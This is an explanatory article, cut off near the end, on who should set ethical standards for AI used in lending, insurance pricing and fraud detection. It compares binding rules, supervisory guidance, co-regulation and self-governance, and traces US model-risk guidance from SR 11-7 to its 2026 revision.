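# Should regulators or the industry set ethical standards for AI in banking and insurance?

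## Who can set ethical standards for AI in banks and insurers

Banks and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who may borrow, what insurance costs, which claims to pay and which customers to investigate. An ethical standard for that AI is a stated requirement on how it may treat people. Most of these standards require fairness between customers, an explanation of decisions, a person accountable for them, and redress, meaning a way for customers to have wrong decisions corrected.

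Legislatures, public authorities, trade associations and individual firms all write ethical standards for AI, and the written standards largely agree. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) reviewed AI policies from Brazil, China, the European Union (EU), Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found recurring themes of reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. Disagreement starts when someone has to decide what "fair" requires of a particular lender, inspect the lender for compliance, and act if it doesn't comply.

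### Three decisions and the models behind them

A model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into an estimate. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Financial authorities tend to favour this definition. Crisanto and colleagues warn that broad definitions can include basic statistical methods that the industry has used for many years.

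A lender can assess an application for a small personal loan with a model fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model picks up which combinations of income, debts and missed payments tended to come before a default. If it estimates that the applicant has a 7% chance of default and the lender's cut-off is 5%, the lender refuses the loan.

Banks differ in how much a person is involved in that refusal. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 of them in 2025. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), employees still make most credit decisions with the model's support, but some banks automate small retail loans. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explains the decision to a customer who asks. That explanation can be hard to give. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025)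 reports that banks in the sample mainly use models made of decision trees, and such a model may add up the results of hundreds of branching yes-or-no questions. An unexplained refusal raises an ethical question because an applicant who learns only that the score was too low cannot spot a mistake in the file or know what to change before applying again.

Insurance pricing raises a question of unequal treatment. Suppose two drivers of the same age have the same car and clean records but live in different postcodes, and the insurer's model sets one premium a third higher. The postcode may accurately reflect local theft and accidents. It may also be a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected trait such as race, in which case deleting race from the data changes little. Insurers now use AI to set premiums using unstructured information from many sources, and each added source is another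 possible proxy. Claims handling has the same problem, since a model that sends some claims for quick payment and others for scrutiny can make one group of customers wait longer.

The danger in fraud detection is wrongful suspicion. A bank's model scores each payment as it happens and flags suspicious ones for an investigator, and the customer may be unable to pay for anything in the meantime. Because fraud is rare, most alerts can be false even when the model is fairly accurate. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it flags 900 frauds and 9,990 honest ones, so about 92% of the alerts are false. Better models help, and banks told the ECB that AI had reduced both false alarms and fraud losses. But a full explanation to a suspected customer would also teach real fraudsters how to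 avoid the next alert, so the remedy that suits a refused borrower is less suitable here.

All three examples involve models that predict one thing. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, raises further problems. The same system may summarise a complaint and draft a refusal letter, so testing it on one task reveals little about how well it does the other, and it can state falsehoods fluently. Agentic AI also takes actions, such as starting a payment, so an error can reach the customer before any employee has seen it.

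### How far adoption has gone

The most recent official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published on 26 October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that replied use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

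Those percentages cover only the firms that answered a voluntary survey, and the regulators caution against comparing years directly because the respondents and scope changed. An economy-wide official survey from early 2025, cited in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Firm size probably explains part of the difference, since large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. The higher figure is likely the better guide for the big banks and insurers that make most of the decisions at issue.

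Agents have spread fast, on a short leash. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% have deployed agents, and the regulators asked how much freedom those agents have:

- 80% use agents that support a human decision.
- 46% have agents that act within predefined rules.
- 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% have agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

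A firm can appear in several of these groups. No more than 9% of firms use agents, or plan to in the coming year, for any one of the sensitive jobs (executing trades, initiating payments, approving customer outcomes).

Continental Europe looks similar. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, received answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring; they cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. So the models used to refuse loans today are mostly of an older and better-understood kind than generative AI.

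### Writing, checking and punishing

Setting an ethical standard can involve writing it, checking whether firms comply, and punishing those that don't, and different bodies often do these tasks. For example, EU legislators wrote the AI Act, which treats credit scoring and some insurance underwriting as high-risk, but the ECB told banks that it will not assess their compliance with the Act because that is the job of a different kind of authority.

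Standards fall into four kinds, depending on who writes and enforces them. A binding rule is a statute or regulation whose breach carries a legal penalty. Supervisory guidance is a supervisor's published expectations, which are not law but may affect how it examines a firm. Under co-regulation, industry writes some or all of the standard and a public authority backs or enforces it. Under self-governance, firms or their associations write and enforce their own standards.

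| Kind | Who writes it | Who checks | Who can punish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Legislature or public authority | Public authority | Authority or court, for the breach itself | The EU AI Act's requirements for credit scoring |
| Supervisory guidance | Supervisor | Supervisor, during examinations | Nobody, for departing from the guidance alone; the supervisor can still act on an unsafe or unfair practice | US banking agencies' guidance on model risk, first issued in 2011 |
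| Co-regulation | Industry, alone or with an authority | Firms, the authority or both | Depends on how far the authority backs the standard | Singapore's 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency |
| Self-governance | Firm or trade association | The same firm or association, or an auditor it hires | The firm can discipline staff; an association can expel a member | A bank's in-house AI policy |

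Singapore uses a soft form of co-regulation. According to The Global City's industry report *AI in financial services* (2026), the country's financial authority created the principles with banks, insurers and technology firms, and they are deliberately non-prescriptive. Public backing gave the principles weight, but they carry no penalty.

General rules can bind a bank's or insurer's use of AI even where no rule is specific to AI. The Global City describes the British approach as non-statutory because UK regulators have written no new AI rules for finance, but that label can mislead. Those regulators rely on general rules, such as the FCA's duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which bind a lender whether or not it uses AI. Many authorities reason the same way. In an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, cited by Crisanto and colleagues, most respondents planned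 no new regulation of AI in finance. Where authorities rely on general rules, somebody still has to work out how those rules apply to a model.

Checking gets harder when the firm didn't build the model. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports from the same UK survey that outside suppliers provide more than half of the systems that firms rate as most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents claim deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, against 77% for their own, and 81% rely on the supplier's assurances and the contract. A bank that knows little about a supplier's system may be unable to tell whether it complies with the standards the bank has adopted.

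### What supervisors do

A supervisor is a public authority that examines individual banks or insurers and can order them to change. To examine a firm's models, the supervisor's staff typically ask for a list of the models in use, pick some important ones, and read the records of how the firm built and tested them. They interview the people responsible and may work through a sample of decisions. Then they write up the problems they found and set deadlines for fixing them.

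If the firm is slow to act, the supervisor can escalate. Powers vary by country, but they commonly include ordering a firm to stop a practice, restricting its business, making a bank hold more capital, imposing fines, barring a manager from the industry and, at the extreme, withdrawing the firm's licence. Most cases end long before that, usually in private. Supervisors keep most findings about individual firms confidential, so outsiders find it hard to judge how well the supervisors' standards work.

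The ECB collects data on banks' use of new technology each year and inspects their digital strategies on site. Its 2025 workshops were not examinations and were much less demanding. They lasted three or four hours per bank, followed a set agenda and involved no follow-up with individual banks. The ECB then published the banks' own account of themselves.

Supervision also has two branches. Prudential supervision aims to keep firms solvent, so that a bank can repay depositors and an insurer can pay claims. Conduct supervision aims to protect customers from unfair treatment. The UK gives these jobs to separate bodies, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, while American state insurance commissioners do both.

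Prudential and conduct supervisors can judge the same model differently. If a lender's model underestimates the risk of default, the bank makes loans that aren't repaid, and the prudential supervisor has reason to worry. If the model overestimates the risk for one ethnic group, the bank turns away customers who would have repaid. It loses a little profit but stays safe, so a supervisor concerned only with solvency has little reason to step in. Prenio and Yong (2021), in *Humans keeping AI in check*, write that bias becomes a prudential matter when it leads to financial exposures for the firm or to large operational and reputational risks. Discrimination that does neither falls outside this definition, so it matters whether a prudential or a conduct authority sets a standard on AI.

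### Outcomes and process

A standard succeeds ethically if customers end up better treated. For unequal treatment, that means a smaller unjustified gap between groups. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. Some of the 15-point gap may reflect real differences in ability to repay. The unjustified part is the gap that remains when the bank compares applicants of equal risk, plus any gap it could remove by switching to another model that predicts just as well. People disagree about where to draw that line, and some would not accept every difference in risk as a justification, but this definition gives outsiders something to measure.

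For refusals, the desired outcome is an accurate reason, which can be tested fairly directly. If the refusal letter gives a short credit history as the reason, lengthening that history in the model's input while changing nothing else should raise the applicant's chances. For redress, the measures would be how many customers challenged a decision, how many won, how long their accounts stayed blocked and whether they got their money back.

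Most of the published evidence is about process, such as whether firms have AI policies, committees and inventories of their models. These are worth having, since a firm can't test a model it has lost track of, but a bank can have all of them and still wrongly turn down applicants. In the UK survey, DIGIT reports, 94% of the firms that answered in full have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half carry out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Nearly half of the insurers in EIOPA's survey have a dedicated AI policy, almost double the share in 2023, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*. About half of the banks in the ECB's workshops had set up special policies or committees for AI, and the ECB noted that the effectiveness of such arrangements is "yet to be measured".

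Processes are easier to measure than outcomes. Measuring a gap in outcomes between ethnic groups requires data on customers' ethnicity, which many lenders don't hold, and an agreed definition of fairness. Prenio and Yong found that official documents on AI in finance typically don't define fairness beyond a request that firms prevent discriminatory outcomes. They also found that consumer protection law in some jurisdictions doesn't explicitly require non-discrimination. A supervisor there who found a gap might struggle to name the rule the bank had broken.

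## The arguments for binding rules and for industry standards

Most scholars think public authorities should set some of a lender's AI policy and leave the rest to the lender, but they disagree about how much firms should decide. Supporters of industry standards mostly cite firms' knowledge of their own models, while the main argument for binding rules is that firms profit from those models.

### What firms know

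A lender's staff know which data went into a credit model, what shortcuts they took and where it performs badly. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, assume that a firm can generally work out how to reach a public goal more easily than government can. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, give examples from drug companies. One American company sent three of its own inspectors to its Australian plant twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. A quality manager slipped understrength samples into the tests to see whether laboratory staff would catch them. A government inspector had no legal power to do this. A bank's auditors could likewise test a credit model with invented applicants who differ only in postcode.

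Ayres and Braithwaite themselves reply that internal inspectors may be more capable than officials but are "not necessarily more willing" to regulate effectively. Coglianese and Lazer agree that firms left alone lack a motive to spend money on public goals or to disclose what they know about the harm they cause. Financial firms may also have little such knowledge to disclose, since they often know little about the models they buy from suppliers.

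Supervisors are also short of staff. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body, inspected 45% of its members. In 1969 the public regulator inspected only 5.5% of the dealers who were not members. Ayres and Braithwaite use these figures to show how far an industry body can extend inspection. But the association was inspecting for breaches of the public regulator's rules, under a federal statute. So the comparison supports having an industry body carry out inspections, but offers little support for having the industry also write the rules and decide the punishments.

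Another risk is capture, where officials who work closely with an industry come to serve its interests. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the cooperation that makes regulation work also makes capture more likely. They propose giving a third party, such as a consumer group, enough access and power to notice when the regulator has become too lenient. Industry standards don't avoid the problem, since the industry is in charge from the start. Loosely worded public standards don't avoid it either, because, as Coglianese and Lazer warn, a captured inspector can exploit ambiguities in the firm's favour.

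### Speed and cost

A trade association can amend its code in weeks, while a statute may take years. Hammer (2024) writes in *Navigating the Neural Network* that uses of AI in finance may already be multiplying faster than policymakers can work out whether existing rules cover them. Licensing each model would be even slower. Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that developers alter some models almost daily and that others keep learning in use, so a supervisor's approval would always be out of date.

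One reply is that an association can loosen its code as quickly as it can tighten it. Another is that much of the law doesn't need rewriting, because standards such as "fair" and "reasonable" still apply when technology changes. In *Hard Law and Soft Law Regulations of Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management*, Buczynski, Steffek and colleagues (2022) found that most financial regulation is technology-neutral by design, and UK regulators make a similar case against AI-specific rules.

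Rules that specify technical details can become outdated, or be ineffective from the start. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of a ban on using race as an input. A model can still discriminate through proxies such as postcodes, and the ban may also stop developers from checking for discrimination. This is a strong objection to that ban, but a weaker one to binding rules in general. A law could instead limit unjustified gaps in approvals between racial groups, or require lenders to search for proxies, whatever technique they use. Coglianese and Crum themselves want the law to make firms manage the risks of AI, with a few specific requirements where the right precaution is obvious.

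Heavy compliance requirements also favour large firms. Suppose an independent check of a credit model costs 400,000 a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lender that takes in 400 million, and 10% for one that takes in 4 million. But a small lender without a rulebook has to write its own, which also costs money. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that officials write a default set of rules and let any firm propose its own version instead. Small firms could then adopt the public default, which may well be cheaper for them than writing their own rules.

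### Why profit and judgement should be separate

Supporters of binding rules argue first that firms have a conflict of interest. A lender that finds an unfair but profitable input has to decide whether to report it. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same difficulty in food safety, where the hazards that only a firm's experts could find were often the ones it had the most reason and opportunity to hide. Hiring an outside auditor only partly solves this problem, because the auditor probably has an incentive to be a little lax with a paying client.

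Ayres and Braithwaite would answer that people within a firm have different motives. Braithwaite saw many coal mine safety directors and nursing directors take an inspector aside to point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix. A bank's fair-lending staff might do the same if they had an inspector to talk to. One administrator said that without inspectors, managers would have no power with the proprietor.

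Customers are badly placed to check compliance themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an Australian code for supermarket checkouts, negotiated between retailers, a public agency and consumer groups, that gave shoppers an item free if they were charged the wrong price. Shoppers could largely enforce the code themselves by comparing the shelf price with the receipt. A borrower who is refused a loan can't compare their treatment with that of similar applicants, and may never suspect that anything went wrong. Truby, Brown and Dahdal (2020) conclude in *Banking on AI* that voluntary codes alone leave customers vulnerable. They want targeted rules before any harm occurs, partly because a crisis would bring a knee-jerk reaction that stifled useful AI.

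Their point about timing is more convincing for financial stability than for fairness. A collapse makes headlines, but a few thousand loans wrongly refused over several years may never cause a crisis or a backlash.

A lender that gives up a profitable but unfair input can lose customers to rivals that keep it, because they can use the extra profit to offer better rates. A binding rule removes that advantage if the authority enforces it on everyone. Defenders of industry codes reply that a trade association can get its members to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite agree that firms often follow an association's advice to cooperate, but the firms do so because the industry faces a political backlash if the arrangement fails. Industry codes therefore work partly because firms believe that legislation could follow.

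Technical skill can't settle choices about values. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people. It would treat equally risky applicants equally, but it would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. To approve 70% of each group, the lender would have to refuse 100 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 100 in group B who wouldn't. Either policy could be called fair. Voters can at least remove legislators who choose badly, but they can't remove a bank's data scientists.

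Public authorities often leave fairness undefined, so firms still have to choose a measure of it. This weakens the claim that binding rules settle questions of value, but it also suggests that legislators could help by defining fairness.

Finally, a code without sanctions may appeal most to firms that need cover more than guidance. Signing is easy, so customers learn little from a signature. Buczynski and colleagues note that many people have doubted self-regulation since the 2008 financial crisis, and the later scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks manipulated, did nothing to restore confidence. Still, according to Ayres and Braithwaite, voluntary programmes stop many breaches that cost the company money, others that neither cost nor make it money, and even a few that are profitable in the short term. Managers commonly ignore the compliance staff about other profitable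 breaches.

For AI, this means that self-governance should work fairly well against mistakes that also hurt the lender, such as a model that turns away good customers, but less well against unfairness that is profitable.

### When an unfair model pays

Suppose a biased input in a credit model earns a lender 10 million and costs its customers 15 million. The supervisor has a 10% chance of detecting it, and the penalty is 50 million. Ayres and Braithwaite, drawing on the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, treat the cost of breaking a rule as the chance of detection multiplied by the cost if detected. Here that is 5 million, so a lender that cares only about money keeps the input and expects to gain 5 million. If the lender also had to repay customers their 15 million when caught, the expected cost would rise only to 6.5 million.

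The expected penalty has to exceed 10 million to change the lender's decision. If the penalty stays at 50 million, the chance of detection must rise above 20%. If the chance of detection stays at 10%, the penalty must rise above 100 million. Smaller increases in both can also be enough.

| Change | Chance of a penalty | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does the input still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
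| None | 10% | 50 million | 5 million | Yes |
| More inspection | 25% | 50 million | 12.5 million | No |
| Heavier penalty | 10% | 120 million | 12 million | No |
| Some of both | 15% | 80 million | 12 million | No |
| Supervisor can prove only half the cases it detects | 5% | 50 million | 2.5 million | Yes |

The last row matters for AI because, as Buckley and colleagues point out, regulators usually have to prove negligence or bad intent, which is harder when nobody can establish how the model reached its results. A supervisor may therefore lose the case even after finding the unfair gap.

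Under self-governance there is no public penalty, so only the threat to its reputation can deter the lender. If the public has a 10% chance of finding out, the scandal would have to cost the lender more than 100 million, nearly seven times what its customers lost. If the chance is 2%, it would have to cost more than 500 million. A household-name bank might fear losses on that scale, but a little-known lender that finds its customers through comparison sites probably wouldn't. Reputational losses add to any penalty, so with a 10% chance of detection and the original 50 million penalty, a reputational loss of just over 50 million would be enough to deter the lender.

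Viscusi and Zeckhauser showed that tightening a standard can lower overall performance by leading firms to stop complying. Suppose a mild standard costs the lender 4 million to meet, and breaking it has an expected cost of 5 million, so the lender complies. If the authority adopts a strict standard that costs 10 million to meet and changes nothing else, the lender stops complying altogether and customers end up worse off than before.

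Real firms are less calculating than this one. Some boards would give up 10 million to avoid cheating their customers, and many managers obey the law because it is the law. A policy that assumes every firm is calculating may also annoy firms that would have cooperated. Ayres and Braithwaite built their theory around this problem.

### Responsive regulation

Under responsive regulation, the regulator adjusts its approach according to how the firm or industry behaves. It starts by cooperating, punishes a firm that takes advantage, and forgives one that reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite call this tit-for-tat, after a strategy from game theory.

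For this approach to work, the regulator needs a range of sanctions, which Ayres and Braithwaite draw as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the bottom, where officials try to persuade the firm to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. A regulator that can only revoke licences is weak, because everyone knows it won't shut down a large firm over a modest offence. Ayres and Braithwaite say that this particular sequence wouldn't suit banking and that each field needs its own. Bank supervisors' existing powers, from private findings to loss of the licence, could serve as the sequence for banking.

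A separate pyramid applies to whole industries. The industry regulates itself at the base, which Ayres and Braithwaite consider the least burdensome approach for taxpayers and firms when it works. If the industry abuses that freedom, the state moves up to "enforced self-regulation", then to ordinary rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to rules with automatic punishment. Their central claim is that most regulation stays near the base when the state is visibly willing to escalate. If they are right, strong public powers make self-regulation more workable.

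Enforced self-regulation is the most original part of the scheme, and it counts as co-regulation in the broad sense. Applied to credit models, it would go roughly like this:

1. The law requires each lender to write its own rules for fair use of AI.
2. The regulator approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak. Consumer groups can comment.
3. The lender sets up an independent internal team to enforce them.
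4. If managers overrule that team, its director must tell the regulator, and commits a crime by staying silent.
5. The regulator audits the team, and can punish breaches of the lender's own rules as breaches of law.

The scheme uses the firm's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. But tit-for-tat requires the regulator to know who has cheated, and an unfair credit model can run for years without an obvious victim. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, asked what such theories offer regulators who struggle to detect violations and to move staff to where they are needed. Ayres and Braithwaite partly answer this by arguing that employees tell inspectors more when they come as friendly persuaders than when they come as police, so cooperation can make detection more likely. But cooperation won't expose a model's flaws if the employees haven't noticed them either.

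### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer ask at what stage of a firm's work the state should step in. Under what they call technology-based regulation, the state tells firms what equipment or method to use. Under performance-based regulation, it sets a result that firms must achieve. Under management-based regulation, which closely resembles enforced self-regulation, it requires firms to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them.

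They recommend the management-based approach mainly when officials can't easily measure the results they care about and firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single method suits them all. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI fits this description because its uses, designs and harms vary widely.

Finance only partly fits Coglianese and Lazer's case for regulating management. Lenders' models do differ and change, but a supervisor with data on applicants' ethnicity can measure gaps in loan approvals fairly easily, which by their reasoning makes a rule about results practical. The case for regulating management is stronger for a chatbot that handles complaints, where harm takes many forms and is hard to count. Their framework also assumes that the public goal is already set, so somebody must decide which kind of fairness to require before the framework can help a lender plan how to achieve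 it.

The results from other industries are mixed but encouraging. In the late 1990s the United States began to require meat and poultry plants to identify and control the points where contamination could occur. When officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations in 44, mostly because their hazard analyses were incomplete. Yet Salmonella in meat had fallen by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons don't control for other causes. Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. The state's toxic emissions fell by 87% over the 1990s, but other New England states without such a programme also did better than average.

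Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how detailed to make it. If it requires only "appropriate" controls, inspectors can't judge compliance consistently, but if it lists every control, firms lose the flexibility that justified the approach. Regulators sometimes compromise by putting general duties in a binding rule and the details in non-binding guidance. Firms may treat the guidance as binding anyway, for example in banking, where the authority that publishes it also examines them.

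### Managers, explanations and AI in finance

Legal scholars who apply this debate to finance mostly take a middle position. Buckley and colleagues doubt that supervisors can police AI from outside, because supervisors know too little about it and their sanctions may have little effect. But they still want the law to require review committees, explanations of how the AI works, and internal checks before and during its use, rather than let firms set their own standards. The law would also hold named senior managers responsible, so they could no longer escape blame by saying that nobody understood the model.

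This would change the deterrence example. The penalty would fall partly on a person who chose to keep the input, whereas a corporate fine falls on shareholders. The supervisor would also need to prove only that the manager failed to check for bias, not how the bias arose. But the effect would depend on what the manager must protect. Australia's 2018 regime for bank executives required them to take reasonable steps to prevent damage to the bank's prudential standing or reputation, and a profitable bias that stayed secret might not damage either.

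Hammer puts more weight on explanation. She would require more explanation for models that could do more harm, and create a senior AI role in US financial regulation to make the agencies' rules more consistent. She accepts that more explainable models may perform worse. Paul, in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, asks whether AI creates new kinds of risk in finance or only enlarges old ones. If it mostly enlarges old ones, better enforcement of existing law may achieve more than new rules. Paul reviews the personal responsibility approach but proposes a different one that draws on the EU's draft AI Act and its grading of systems by risk.

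### Four questions for each case

Much of this disagreement is about facts that vary from one arrangement to another, such as how often breaches come to light. Four questions help to compare real cases:

- Who wrote the standard? If firms did, they probably also chose what counts as fair.
- Who could see inside the model? A supervisor with legal access but no one able to interpret the model is little better off than a customer.
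- What did a breach cost? The answer includes the chance of detection, the damage to reputation and any penalty that a manager paid personally.
- Did customers' treatment change? The meat plants broke the planning rules while contamination fell, so compliance records alone can't settle this.

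## The US guidance on model risk from 2011 to 2026

From April 2011 to April 2026, American banks built and checked their credit models under guidance that wasn't law. The guidance came from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Fed letter that carried it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017.

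Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. SR 11-7 followed the management-based approach that Coglianese and Lazer describe. It set out how banks should manage their models but left them to decide how accurate the models had to be. It carried no legal penalty, unlike the food safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer studied.

### One loan model, step by step

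Suppose a bank's analysts build a model for small personal loans from the records of 50,000 past borrowers, and the bank plans to refuse anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 5%.

The bank first has to work out whether the guidance applies. The Fed and the OCC defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. A model has an input part (here, the application form and credit record), a processing part (the formula) and a reporting part that presents the result to whoever acts on it. The definition also covers a scorecard that a loan officer draws up from experience, if it produces a number.

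The bank then adds the model to its inventory, a central list of models in use, in development or recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned checks. The restrictions matter because even a sound model can cause harm if someone misuses it. For example, if the analysts built this one for existing customers with salaries, a manager who uses it for self-employed people who are new to the bank creates model risk.

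During development, the analysts write down what the model is for, explain why they chose this method, and check that the 50,000 past borrowers resemble future applicants. They test the model on extreme inputs and under different economic conditions. The Fed and the OCC also valued comments from the managers who would use the model, but warned that people are less likely to challenge a result that helps them. For example, a lending manager with sales targets will complain if a model refuses too many people, but will probably keep quiet if it approves too many.

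Next comes validation, a check that the model works as intended and within known limits. Normally the people who do it should neither have built the model nor use it, and should have no stake in the answer. Their work has three parts:

- They assess the model's conceptual soundness by reviewing its design and comparing it with alternatives. They also change the inputs slightly. If a 1% rise in income moves an applicant's estimated chance of default from 3% to 9%, the model is unstable.
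- They monitor the model in use. If loan officers often overrule it and their decisions turn out better, it probably needs rebuilding. The validators can also compare its estimates with another model's or with data from credit bureaus.
- They analyse outcomes, which means comparing predictions with what borrowers actually did.

In the outcomes analysis, the bank might compare actual defaults with the 400 it expected from 10,000 loans with an average predicted default rate of 4%. If the predictions are right and borrowers default independently, the total should fall between about 360 and 440 in 95% of cases. A total of 520 would be far outside that range, and the bank would have to find out whether the economy changed or the model left something out. Because loans last for years, the Fed and the OCC also suggested early warning measures, which for this bank could be missed first payments.

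If the validators find serious faults, the bank should reject the model or restrict it tightly until someone fixes them. Even a model that passes should get a review at least once a year.

The guidance from the Fed and the OCC relied on what they called "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can force changes. They thought it required incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model on time, and has no influence if the head of lending can ignore them. To test influence, the guidance suggested looking for cases in which a bank changed a model because of its validators.

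The board of directors is ultimately responsible, though it generally delegates the work to senior managers. The board or its delegates approve the bank's policies on models and review them every year. Internal auditors check that everyone followed the policies and that the validators were independent and competent.

The same principles apply if the bank buys the loan model from a supplier. The supplier should provide evidence of how it built and tested the model and where the model performs badly. The supplier may keep the code secret, but the bank then has to rely more on changing the inputs, comparing the results with those of other models, and tracking its own borrowers. The bank also needs a plan in case the supplier goes out of business.

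### How the guidance gained force

The authorities presented SR 11-7 as guidance they expected banks to follow. The OCC (2011) announced it as a "clear statement of expectations", and the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), explained that both banks and supervisors would use the guidance to assess how banks managed their models. The Fed keeps full-time examiners at the largest banks. An examiner who found that nobody independent had validated a loan model could write that up as a problem and set a deadline for fixing it. The bank could reply that guidance isn't law, but it had reason to comply because the same people would examine it again the following year.

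In 2019 a senator asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Fed hadn't sent SR 11-7. The Fed told GAO that its supervisory letters aren't binding. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), GAO concluded that SR 11-7 was still a rule, because it set expectations for all the banks the Fed supervises and could lead them to change their core activities. The Act's definition of a rule includes non-binding guidance, so the decision didn't make it illegal to depart from SR 11-7.

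Small banks may also have felt bound by the guidance. In 2025 the OCC issued a bulletin to clarify that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, probably because some bankers or examiners had read the recommended annual review as an obligation.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC announced the new guidance to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

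| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All banks under the Fed and the OCC, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with assets above $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific mention | Excluded |
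| Timing of validation | Before use where feasible, then a review at least once a year | Usually before use, though urgent business need can justify a delay; no fixed interval afterwards |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No stated role |
| Departure from the guidance | No promise of leniency | No supervisory criticism for the departure itself |
| Model risk | Potential for "adverse consequences" | Potential for "adverse financial consequences" |

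The new guidance keeps most of the steps. It still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a large bank's loan model. It also keeps effective challenge, with much the same requirements for expertise, independence and standing. But it mostly describes what "sound practice" involves, whereas the 2011 text set out what banks "should" do.

The promise not to criticise banks for departing from the guidance is a bigger change. Examiners can still act on a violation of law, or on an unsafe or unsound practice that results from poor management of model risk. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank with $50 billion in assets never validated a loan model behind $20 million of lending. Under SR 11-7, the examiner could cite the missing validation. Now the examiner has to connect it to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, which may be difficult because the loans make up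 only 0.04% of the bank's assets.

The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden, and the American Bankers Association, a trade body, welcomed it. An opinion writer in the trade newspaper American Banker argued that SR 11-7 suited predictable statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to large language models had slowed thoughtful use of them. But the writer objected that the agencies had removed a framework without replacing it. Another contributor to the newspaper defended the new flexibility as realistic about the technology, and added that examiners would still care how a system's output reaches customers.

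Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, wants the agencies to extend the guidance to generative and agentic AI, which they excluded. It argues that banks are left to govern their riskiest and least understood systems "with no rulebook". The agencies did tell banks to rely on their own risk management for tools outside the guidance. They also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

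The exclusion makes little difference to most refusals today if American banks resemble the 13 in the ECB's workshops, none of which used generative AI for credit scoring. It will matter more as banks use agents to handle the steps before and after the older models. Suppose an agent collects an applicant's payslips, enters the income into the loan model, and sends out the decision. The guidance covers the model but not the agent, so if the agent misreads a payslip, a properly validated model can produce a wrongful refusal.

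### Whether either text requires fair treatment

Neither text requires banks to treat customers fairly. The 2011 guidance uses the word "discriminatory" only in the phrase "discriminatory power", which means a model's ability to rank risky borrowers above safe ones. It also directs banks to identify and justify "data proxies", meaning substitutes for data the bank lacks, but does not mention inputs that stand in for race.

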